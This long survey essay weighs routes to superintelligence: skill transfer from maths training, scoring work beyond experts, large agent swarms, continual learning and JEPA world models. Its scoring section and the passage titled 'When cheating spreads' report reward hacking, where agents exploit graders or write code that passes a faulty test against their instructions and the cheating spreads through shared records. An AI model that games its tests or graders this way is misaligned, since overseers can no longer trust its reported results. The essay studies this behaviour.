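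Superintelligence would require skill in nearly every field, including many where answers are hard to check. If training in mathematics and programming made models better at everything, developers would not need a verifier for each field.

The evidence is mixed on whether training a model on one kind of task improves it at others. Cheng and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help on every other task.

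One of the clear successes was on a reasoning puzzle called BoxNet, where training on mathematics raised the share of problems Qwen solved from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt, and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which reinforcement learning carried over to new tasks better than training a model to imitate worked solutions. In their own tests, imitation caused broader forgetting, although it produced the better Qwen model on a set of difficult science questions.

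They attribute the pattern to the strategies that training favours. If a method works on the training problems, the model becomes more likely to use it on problems that look similar. This helps when the method suits the new problem, but hurts performance when it displaces the only methods that would work. A wider mix of training tasks might reduce the damage. Frontier developers use far larger models and probably much more varied tasks, so these experiments may understate how well skills carry over in their systems.

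The 2025 Olympiad result is encouraging because its answers were not easy to check automatically. Each problem calls for a written proof several pages long instead of a short numerical answer, according to Scientific American. The Decoder reports that former medallists graded the proofs, and that OpenAI said it had not trained the model specifically for the competition. So either the skill carried over from problems with short answers to long arguments, or OpenAI had found a way to train on long arguments directly. Either would be useful, but both are still within mathematics.

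Experiments on transfer are also biased, because researchers usually measure it on other benchmarks with scorable answers. They know much less about whether training in mathematics makes a model better at writing a business plan or a legal strategy. Claude Fable 5.2's mixed results on freelance projects suggest that models' abilities remain much more uneven than their mathematics would imply. Developers will probably have to train models directly for much of this work rather than rely on transfer alone.

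### Who scores superhuman work?

Training directly requires trustworthy scores, which are already difficult to get at the level of human experts. OpenAI first thought its answer to another First Proof problem was probably correct, then accepted that it was wrong after outside analysis. In October it withdrew three of the 722 papers within a day of releasing them because a sign error had invalidated an argument on which all three depended (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

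The problem gets worse as AI improves. By Genewein and colleagues' definition, an ASI would do work that takes tens of thousands of experts ten years. A panel of experts could not redo that work to check it, and might not understand why one attempt was better than another.

A scorer with a low error rate can still reward mostly wrong answers when problems are hard. Suppose a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and the scorer accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. In 100,000 attempts, it will accept 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so about ten in eleven rewarded attempts are wrong. Reinforcement learning will then make the model better at producing wrong answers that the scorer accepts.

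In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same few targets repeatedly, and it scored more points than human players without finishing the race. Similarly, a programming model can write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. More capable models may find subtler faults in a scoring system, including ones its designers cannot see.

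One proposed remedy is to use AI models as graders. A grader can read a long answer, compare it with a list of criteria and look for mistakes in individual steps. It is much cheaper than an expert, and checking work is often easier than producing it, so a grader need not be as capable as the model it scores. Graders should also improve as models do. However, a grader built on a similar model may share its blind spots, and reinforcement learning tends to teach the model to exploit them. As with synthetic data, repeated training could also pull the model towards the grader's biases. Developers can catch some of these problems by comparing grades with expert judgements, but this gets harder once the work exceeds the experts' abilities.

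Formal proof is far more reliable. A mathematician or a model writes the argument in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. For many results, this used to be too much work. An OpenAI model settled a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI explains that this was mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. AI can now do much of this work. The model that produced OpenAI's ten results in August formalised all of them, and 42% of the October results came with complete Lean proofs.

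Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, since a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless. This is fairly easy for the zeta-function result because the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. Developers can extend the method to parts of software and hardware design, where they can state exactly what a system must do, but nobody knows how to write a comparable specification for a good history book or a wise policy.

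Developers can also set open-ended goals, rewarding measurable results that leave room for improvement instead of marking answers right or wrong. Such results include a faster program, a more accurate forecast or a win against an earlier version of the model. Scoring a result does not require understanding how the system achieved it. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that have found faster algorithms for matrix multiplication and improved the design of production chips, and both kinds of work suit this approach. Open-ended goals could plausibly take systems past human level, but the measure still has to capture what people want, as the boat race shows.

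Feedback from the real world can also be slow or ambiguous. A new drug may need years of trials, and the effects of an economic policy may never be clear. Khatri and colleagues needed 768 scores for each training step, and their longest run took 7,400 steps. For work like drug development or economic policy, developers would have to replace most of the real outcomes with simulations or AI graders, whose errors the model could learn to exploit.

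## Many copies working together

Better training makes each copy of a model more capable, but a developer can also run many copies at once and have them share a task. Some researchers think this could be enough for superintelligence even if no single copy surpassed the best human experts.

### The population argument

Suppose a developer has a model that works as well as a human expert, and a data centre that can run a million copies of it, each ten times as fast as a person. In one year the copies would do ten million person-years of work. That is 50 times DeepMind's bar for ASI, which is 200,000 person-years of expert work in about a year.

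Companies and research institutes already do things no individual could, and Genewein and colleagues expect the same of groups of AGI agents, such as fully automated corporations. They think such groups might reach ASI even if individual systems, unable to form new concepts, levelled off near human ability.

The argument relies on simply adding up person-years. This is roughly right only if the work can be divided, the copies contribute more together than one would alone, and errors don't spread through the group faster than it corrects them. The quality of each copy matters too, since a million AGIs with only average mathematical ability would probably not prove a major theorem.

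### How developers organise agents

In most systems, a lead agent divides the task among other agents. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, uses planner agents to split up a goal and worker agents to carry out the pieces. The planners run on the most capable models and the workers generally on faster, cheaper ones. When Cursor had its agents rebuild the database program SQLite, different mixes of models produced work of similar quality at very different costs. How the agents were organised mattered more than the mix of models. The new design reached 80% on Cursor's measure in four hours, while an older one went so badly wrong that Cursor paused it before its second hour.

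Delegation also helps when a job is too big for one model's working memory. *The swarm that designs itself*, by the company Doubleword, describes a security audit of 512 code files, about 2.4 million tokens. A lead agent designed a team of workers, each of which read only part of the code. Doubleword concluded that such a team can beat a single agent on both cost and results when the work splits easily, but this was one test by a company that promotes the method.

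Agents often record what they have tried in shared files, and some systems add agents to check the others' work. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that he had expected people to design these organisations as they would a company, but now thinks models can learn to organise the work themselves. Genewein and colleagues also discuss markets in which prices and auctions would coordinate the agents, citing Qi and colleagues' *Economy of Minds* (2026).

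Communication takes a lot of computation in any of these arrangements, because one agent has to write each message and every recipient has to read it. If 10,000 agents each sent a 500-token message to all the others, each agent would have to read 5 million tokens, about the length of 40 novels, and the group would read 50 billion in total.

A hierarchy avoids most of this reading but loses information. If each planner manages ten agents, a finding by one of 10,000 workers is summarised four times before it reaches the lead agent. If each summary keeps 90% of the useful detail, about two thirds of it reaches the lead agent. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI organisations could have fewer layers than human ones, since an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee. But that executive would have to read the same 5 million tokens, which would require a very large working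 memory or many copies of itself.

### Work that has to happen in order

Some steps can't start until others have finished. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* applies to agents a rule about parallel computing that Gene Amdahl presented in 1967. If a share s of the work is strictly sequential and n agents divide the rest perfectly, then:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 5% of the work must be done sequentially, the speed-up can never exceed 1/0.05, or 20. The table shows how quickly a group approaches that limit as it grows. The last column also assumes, hypothetically, that coordinating each agent lengthens the job by 0.01% of the time one agent would need to do the whole job.

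| Agents | Speed-up, 5% sequential | Speed-up, 0.1% sequential | Speed-up, 5% sequential, with coordination cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 91 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 500 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 19.96 | 909 | 0.95 |

If 5% of the work must be done in sequence, going from 100 agents to 10,000 raises the speed-up only from about 17 times to about 20 times, even if coordination takes no time. When coordination time is included, 10,000 agents are slower than one. *Do More Agents Help?* reports a similar pattern in tests of language-model agents, where adding agents helps less and less, then makes performance worse as coordination takes up more of the effort.

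In real projects, sequential steps are usually scattered through the work. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when its prerequisites are complete. The longest chain of steps sets the minimum time. If a task has 1,000 equal steps and the longest chain has 50, no number of agents can finish it more than 20 times as fast as one agent.

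Running the copies faster overcomes this limit because it speeds up the sequential steps too. If each copy runs ten times as fast as a person, a 20-fold gain from using many copies becomes a 200-fold gain over one person. Neither more copies nor faster ones would shorten the wait for a crop to grow or a patient to recover.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The best-known success of a large group of agents is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, described in its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions with a $1 million prize for each. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Some groups tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, and others looked for a case where it breaks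 down.

Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding agent, Codex, to share each group's most useful ideas with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

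The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 48,000 per message. If all 10,000 ran throughout, each sent only about three messages an hour, so they must have done most of their work alone. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That is thousands of times the estimated cost of a typical result in OpenAI's October collection. A dispute over credit followed because OpenAI had started after hearing a rumour about unpublished work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work, but it cannot rule out that data from the mathematicians' use of its products helped to improve its models.

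The run shows that thousands of agents can work together on one very hard problem without losing coordination. It is weaker evidence that the number of agents was decisive, because OpenAI published no comparison with a smaller group or a single agent. The company also switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through, and people made some of the important decisions. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Most of the October results came from one agent with one prompt, so the underlying model probably accounts for much of the success. Still, a single agent writing at the same average speed would have needed about a century to produce 130 billion tokens. Unless nearly all of that text was redundant, only a group could have finished within a week.

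### Groups against single agents

A fairer test gives one agent as many tokens as the whole group. Toby Ord's essay *Swarm Scaling*, as summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*, makes this comparison. A group of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to perform equally well. Each member therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the group, working in parallel, could in theory finish in about half the time.

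Ord finds that multiplying the number of agents by ten improves performance about as much as giving one agent 3 to 5 times as many tokens. In symbols, n agents with T tokens each perform like one agent with n^λ × T tokens, where λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. Economists use a similar parameter to describe how researchers "step on each other's toes".

If the rule held for 10,000 agents, they would work 81 to 625 times as fast as one agent (3^4 to 5^4) and use 16 to 123 times as many tokens for the same result. One agent could then have matched the Navier–Stokes run in between ten months and six years. This is a long extrapolation, and nobody has shown that a single agent can keep making progress for years, but it suggests that the extra agents mainly saved time.

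Groups of agents sometimes produce better answers as well as faster ones. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* compares five ways of organising agents, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on tasks such as web browsing and financial analysis. Groups did much better than a single agent on some tasks that divide into parallel parts. They often gained little on more sequential tasks, and sometimes did worse.

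### Naam's case against swarms

The futurist Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that more agents mainly add speed. They can solve many problems sooner, but their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. When Naam extends the curves from existing experiments to a billion agents, the gains are orders of magnitude smaller than those assumed in models of runaway AI progress. Naam therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. Naam acknowledges that the data are limited, and a better way to divide problems among agents could change the conclusion.

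The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the essay on the blog Noahpinion, finds parts of it persuasive but isn't sure how much it matters while the underlying models keep improving. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had suggested two weeks earlier that returns could rise as developers learn to make agents coordinate. Mollick's experience gives some support to that hope, although a model that organises agents well may not solve harder problems with them.

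Naam is probably right that today's groups gain more in speed than in depth. This is a serious objection to the idea that numbers alone would produce Bostrom's quality superintelligence, but it is less of a problem for meeting DeepMind's standard, which is based on what a system can do in a limited time. Human groups have diminishing returns too, so the important question is whether returns diminish more for copies than for people.

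Ord's formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose λ is 0.7 for human experts. Then 20,000 of them working for ten years achieve what one expert would in about 10,000 years, since 20,000^0.7 ≈ 1,025. Copies that work at expert level and ten times human speed would need the following numbers to match this in one year:

- If λ is also 0.7 for the copies, 20,000 are enough.
- If λ is 0.5, they need about a million.
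- If λ is 0.4, they need about 34 million.

The figure for human experts is an assumption. Researchers have only begun to measure λ, and nobody has measured it for groups this large. A small difference in how well copies cooperate changes the required number more than a thousandfold, so the population argument could succeed or fail depending on λ.

### Copies share blind spots

Genewein and colleagues attribute the success of human groups mainly to people working in parallel and to specialists doing together what a uniform group could not. Today's AI groups get the first benefit but often little of the second, because their "specialists" are usually the same model with different instructions. Whether such a group can achieve more than its members' separate efforts combined is an open question.

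Shared weaknesses can make extra copies much less useful. In the earlier example, 100 attempts turned a 2% chance of success into 87%. Suppose instead that the model has a 4% chance on half of all problems and no chance on the rest. The average chance is still 2%, but 100 attempts would solve only about 49% of the problems, and a million would solve no more than 50%.

Checking has the same weakness. If three independent reviewers each miss 10% of errors, only 0.1% of errors will get past all three, but three copies that miss the same errors will catch no more than one would.

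Developers can give copies different instructions, as OpenAI did, or train some of them on different experience. They can also mix models from several companies, but those models may have learned from much of the same text. None of these methods guarantees that any copy will have the missing idea.

### When cheating spreads

Agents that read one another's work can also pick up bad habits. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the test, or it could cheat by writing code specifically to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

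Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. But among agents who saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw the cheats in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. The cheating in the networks did not carry over to the next problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

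The results varied greatly between models. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% for one OpenAI model and from 44% to 96% for another. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's Claude Code on it 200 times. Again, no run copied the cheat, but none removed it.

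Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test that made cheating tempting, so the high rates of cheating may not be typical of real projects. The way cheating spreads is a more general concern. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that they can learn a working method even from a rejected one. Shared memory is useful because agents adopt solutions that worked for others, but the same tendency could spread an honest mistake, such as a false step in a proof. Developers could reduce the danger by checking work before it enters the shared record and keeping rejected attempts out of it.

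### Where numbers could be enough

Groups of AI agents look most promising when the agents can work separately and a program can easily check their results. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and translated a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. Such work is easy to divide by file or function. A million expert-level copies could probably outperform any human organisation at it, even with steep diminishing returns. The same may be true of searching for proofs, as long as at least one copy has a realistic chance of finding each important idea.

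Running more copies helps much less with a long argument in which every step depends on the last, or with research that has to wait for physical experiments. It may also help little with work that nobody can reliably judge, even if the work is easy to divide. A million copies could write a million plans for reforming a health service in an afternoon, but if the copies ranking the plans shared the mistaken assumptions of the copies that wrote them, the plan they chose might be no better than the first one written.

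## Memory and learning after training

People who spend a year on a project learn a great deal about it, but a language model normally gains nothing lasting from its work, because its developer fixes its parameters before releasing it. A million copies could work for a year and finish with the same parameters they started with. Continual learning, or lasting improvement from experience after the main training has ended, would change that. Researchers disagree about how far AI can get without it.

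### Fixed parameters and a limited context

During a job, a model takes in new information only through its context, which holds the instructions, documents, tool results and its own earlier output. It calculates each new token from this context and its parameters, which stay fixed. If a user corrects an error on Monday, the correction stays in the context and the model can act on it. A new session on Tuesday starts with an empty context, so the model may well repeat the error.

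Developers release updated parameters every few weeks or months rather than after each conversation, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). One reason is cost. Chips can serve many users together if those users share the same parameters, whereas a private copy of a trillion-parameter model would take up 2 terabytes per user. Another reason is that a changed model has to be tested again. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning in deployment is the loss of certification, not the chip time, because benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals no longer apply once the parameters change.

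### Longer contexts and written notes

The simplest remedy is to keep more in the context. This preserves the exact wording of everything the model has seen, but the context has limited space. Suppose an office worker reads, hears and writes 20,000 words a day, or about 27,000 tokens. A context of 175,000 tokens would be full in under seven working days, and one of a million tokens in less than two months. Long contexts also require a lot of computation. In the standard design, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

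When the context is full, an agent can drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, which is called compaction. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compared the two on a set of puzzle games. The official test setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and its oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, and the model scored 13.3%. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the same model scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth as many tokens, because it no longer had to work out each game again at every turn.

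An agent can also write notes to a file and read them in later sessions. If the notes grow too long for the context, a retrieval system searches them and adds only the most relevant passages. Notes take few resources, people can read and correct them, and any number of copies of the agent can share them. But they contain only what the model selected to record, and retrieval can miss a useful note that does not resemble the current question.

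Asawa, Glaze and colleagues tested several of these methods in *Continual Learning Bench* (2026). In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that has cryptic table names and lists some prices in cents and others in dollars, depending on the product. The agent can make up to 15 queries per question and scores higher the fewer it makes, so its score should improve as it learns how the database works. Halfway through, the tables change, and some of what it has learned becomes wrong.

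To separate learning from existing skill, the researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%. The best system in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context, gained 25.4%. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%, and a more elaborate memory system called ACE gained only 8.6%, at the highest cost. Agents often failed to revise mistaken early conclusions even when feedback contradicted them. Asawa and colleagues used models from the first half of 2026, which are now well behind the frontier, so newer models might do considerably better with the same methods.

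### Catastrophic forgetting

Changing the parameters avoids the limits of the context, but new training tends to damage what the model has already learned. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

A model with two parameters can show how training on new examples can damage what a model has already learned. Suppose the model predicts whether an animal can fly by adding one number if it has wings and another if it is light. Both numbers start at 0.5. A sparrow has wings and is light, so it gets 1, which is correct. An ostrich has wings but is not light, so it gets 0.5, when the right answer is 0. If the developer now trains the model only on ostriches, the number for wings falls to 0 and the number for lightness stays at 0.5. The model now gives the correct answer for an ostrich, but it gives a sparrow 0.5 instead of 1.

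The model could have got both animals right with 0 for wings and 1 for lightness, but nothing in the ostrich data pushed the number for lightness up. If the developer mixes sparrows back into the training data, a technique called replay, the algorithm finds that solution. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes access to old data during training as the most reliable available defence against forgetting.

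Large models forget partly because further training makes tokens that are absent from the new text less likely. Each pretraining step makes the correct next token more likely and all others slightly less likely. If a developer continues this training on Korean text, many English tokens are never the correct answer, so every step lowers their probability. Each reduction is tiny, but the usual training algorithm scales updates by their recent size, which turns small, steady updates into full-sized ones. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) found forgetting concentrated in the output parameters for these absent tokens. A one-line change to the algorithm removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in models of up to 12 billion parameters, without replay and without making the new material harder to learn. In one Korean test, the change and replay together removed about 80%.

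### Changing the parameters

Developers already retrain their models periodically. They can collect records of how people use a model, select the useful ones and train the next version on them, mixing in old data to prevent forgetting. Every copy of the new version then benefits. But the process is slow, and it works better for lessons that many users need than for the habits of one office, whose records may be private. Its benefit is also hard to measure, because developers change many other things between versions.

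Smaller updates could be faster and more personal. A popular method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction. For a layer with an 8,000 × 8,000 table of parameters, or 64 million numbers, the correction is the product of an 8,000 × 16 table and a 16 × 8,000 table, which together have 256,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. At that ratio, a personal correction for a trillion-parameter model would take up about 8 gigabytes, instead of 2 terabytes for a full copy. These updates also cause less forgetting, but they can store less.

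*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested several such methods by teaching Qwen3 models twenty facts, one after another. The models used a new fact better when they had learned it from varied examples than from strict repetition. Later updates often disrupted earlier facts, but the right answer sometimes kept a raised probability even though the model had stopped using it. Some forgetting may therefore be a failure to use knowledge rather than a loss of it. *CLaaS* (2026) updates a model from feedback on its work in deployment, while replaying earlier experiences. These experiments are encouraging, but an employee learns far more than twenty facts in a month.

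A more radical option is a model whose memory is a small network that keeps changing its parameters as the model reads, usually more when a passage is surprising. This memory has a fixed size, so the computation needed for each token does not grow with the length of the input, but it has to compress what it reads and loses detail. In *Titans* (2024), Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni of Google reported that a design of this kind could find facts hidden in texts of more than two million tokens. This mainly tests recall and does not show that a model can build up a skill over months.

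### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to work out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Scores depend on how many actions the agent needs compared with people who completed the same level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that human testers had one attempt per game, and that at least two people beat each game.

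In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The table combines figures from ARC Prize and OpenAI with the November scores that Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
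|---|---|---|---|
| Best frontier models | March | under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in the standard setup when it used little reasoning per move, and 98% in the adapted setup, which let it keep its earlier thoughts. Keeping those thoughts therefore helped it far more than thinking harder did. At maximum effort in the adapted setup, it also needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels.

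So a model with fixed parameters can learn an unfamiliar system at least as efficiently as people do, if the system is simple and everything fits in the model's context. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. They also don't require an agent to improve over many sessions.

*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether three leading models would improve at Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game, by playing it 30 times each. The models could take notes, and only the last fifth of their games counted, so they had good reason to experiment early. None improved. They mostly stuck to one or two types of deck and kept making the same tactical mistakes, and all stayed far below an expert's 20 points out of 21. They were evidently better at using good notes than at writing them, since a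 written strategy guide raised their scores by 2 to 3.5 points and a more detailed guide later helped more.

By October, GPT-6 Astra was getting perfect scores in over half its attempts, but it relied on a single overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. Finding the card was clever, but it is little evidence of steady improvement through practice. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* provides more favourable evidence. It gives agents very long tasks with detailed feedback, and finds that their learning speed has doubled about every three months across generations of models. Perhaps models learn well when they get feedback on their mistakes, but badly when they have to work out what went wrong from a final score.

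Notes can also pass knowledge between models. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (2026), Bedi had one model write manuals for the public games. A cheaper model using those manuals scored 96.4, slightly above the human baseline. A company could use such notes to spread one copy's discoveries to all the others within minutes. But the manuals in effect gave the cheaper model the answers, so its score doesn't show that it became better at learning.

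### Longer tasks and paid work

If lasting learning were essential for long jobs, progress should slow down as tasks get longer. METR measures this with its 50% time horizon. It has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve for the chance p that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. The horizon measures how difficult tasks are for people, not how long the model runs. The model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little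 over two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks near that length and never solved another third.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) measured a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR's update of November 2026, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach a working year in about 20 months.

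The trend is more reliable than the exact figure. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's earlier data, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), found that uncertainty about how long tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10% but could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian calculates that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

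The choice of people to compare models with matters more for continual learning. METR uses skilled people who are new to the project, such as freelancers or new hires. An experienced employee might finish the same task much faster. A model with a week-long time horizon can therefore do what a newcomer does in a week, but it may not match someone who has spent two years learning the job.

The Remote Labor Index, which compares agents' freelance work with a professional's, has a similar limitation. Freelance projects usually come with a written brief and end on delivery, so they suit a worker who remembers nothing from earlier ones. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index, to 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, which is rapid progress for systems that do not learn on the job.

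Models look weaker at work that depends on knowing an organisation. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares extrapolations of METR's trend in task length with AI companies' internal records. The extrapolated task lengths at 80% success were 33 times OpenAI's own figure for the same model and 41 times Google's. Naam's figures for September imply that OpenAI's models were 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

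That gap probably exaggerates the weakness. If more than one in five real tasks of every length is impossible or too vague for anyone to finish, even a perfect worker cannot be 80% reliable. A lack of learning is also only one possible cause of the weakness. METR's update included tasks that need judgement, such as designing new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People may acquire such judgement through years of practice, but models may also lack it because reinforcement learning needs answers that a program can score.

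### A missing ingredient or an engineering problem?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that large language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their argument that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating. On this view, a model with fixed parameters is like a permanent new hire who can read about a job but never builds up the unwritten knowledge that makes a professional worth keeping. Sutton thinks the problem can be solved, and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

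The alternative is to treat memory as an engineering problem. Like people, a model can rely on notes and files, and it can read them far faster. The next version of the model can learn in training whatever the notes miss, and all copies then have that knowledge at once. Results from the past year support this view more than many critics would have expected. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index rose enormously, and two changes to how OpenAI's models handled their context closed much of the remaining gap on ARC-AGI-3.

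However, frequent new models may be a poor substitute for learning in very fast systems. If copies work at 10 to 100 times human speed, as Amodei expects, each would do between 20 months and nearly 17 years of human work in the two months between versions. A group of agents trying to outdo ten years of expert research would have to develop new concepts and get better at using them long before the next release. The group would have to store all of this learning in its notes, unless developers updated the parameters much more often.

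For jobs that take a newcomer about a week, the engineering view now seems more convincing. For expertise that takes months or years to build, the question is open, and a few results would help to settle it:

- **Repeated practice.** If a fixed model with its own notes climbed steadily towards expert scores in Earthborne Rangers, without a single trick to exploit, that would be strong evidence for the engineering view. Continued failure by much more capable models would favour Sutton.
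- **Comparison with experienced staff.** METR could time people who already know a project. If models kept pace with newcomers but fell steadily further behind these veterans as tasks got longer, missing knowledge of the job would be a likely cause.
- **A long trial in one job.** A company could give the same model the same work for six months in two versions, one with notes only and one whose parameters it also updated every night. If the first stopped improving after a few weeks while the second carried on, notes would not be enough. If both kept improving at the same rate as a good new employee, continual learning in the parameters would be a convenience rather than a requirement.

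## Designs proposed in place of large language models

Most developers are trying to fix the weaknesses of language models by adding to them, but some well-known researchers would rather start from a different design. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said before leaving the company in 2025 that scaling language models would not lead to human-level AI. Investors have since put at least about a billion dollars into each of three companies pursuing other designs, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

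### Predicting the gist of a scene

LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), is a way to build a world model without predicting every detail of the world.

Suppose a camera films a ball rolling towards the edge of a table, with a tree in the window behind it. A model that predicts pixels has to guess the position of every leaf, which is impossible and useless. A JEPA predicts a compressed description of the scene instead:

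1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the present scene x into a list of numbers, E(x), called a representation.
2. A predictor takes this representation and a possible action a, and estimates the representation of the next scene.
3. The encoder also processes the scene y that actually followed, and the training algorithm reduces the distance between the two:

loss = |P(E(x), a) − E(y)|

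This loss doesn't reward the encoder for recording the leaves, so the system can drop what it can't predict and keep the ball. But an encoder that gave every scene the same representation would have a loss of zero and be useless. Designers prevent this in several ways, for example by penalising representations that vary too little from scene to scene.

A planner can then use the predictor to compare actions before the robot takes any. It encodes a picture of the goal, predicts where many sequences of actions would lead, and picks the sequence that ends closest to the goal. The robot takes the first action in that sequence, looks again and makes a new plan.

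Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the best demonstration of this design so far. Meta trained it in 2025 on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of footage from robots. A robot arm using it picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in 65–80% of attempts. The strongest argument for the design is that V-JEPA 2 needed so little robot data, because it had already learned from video how objects behave.

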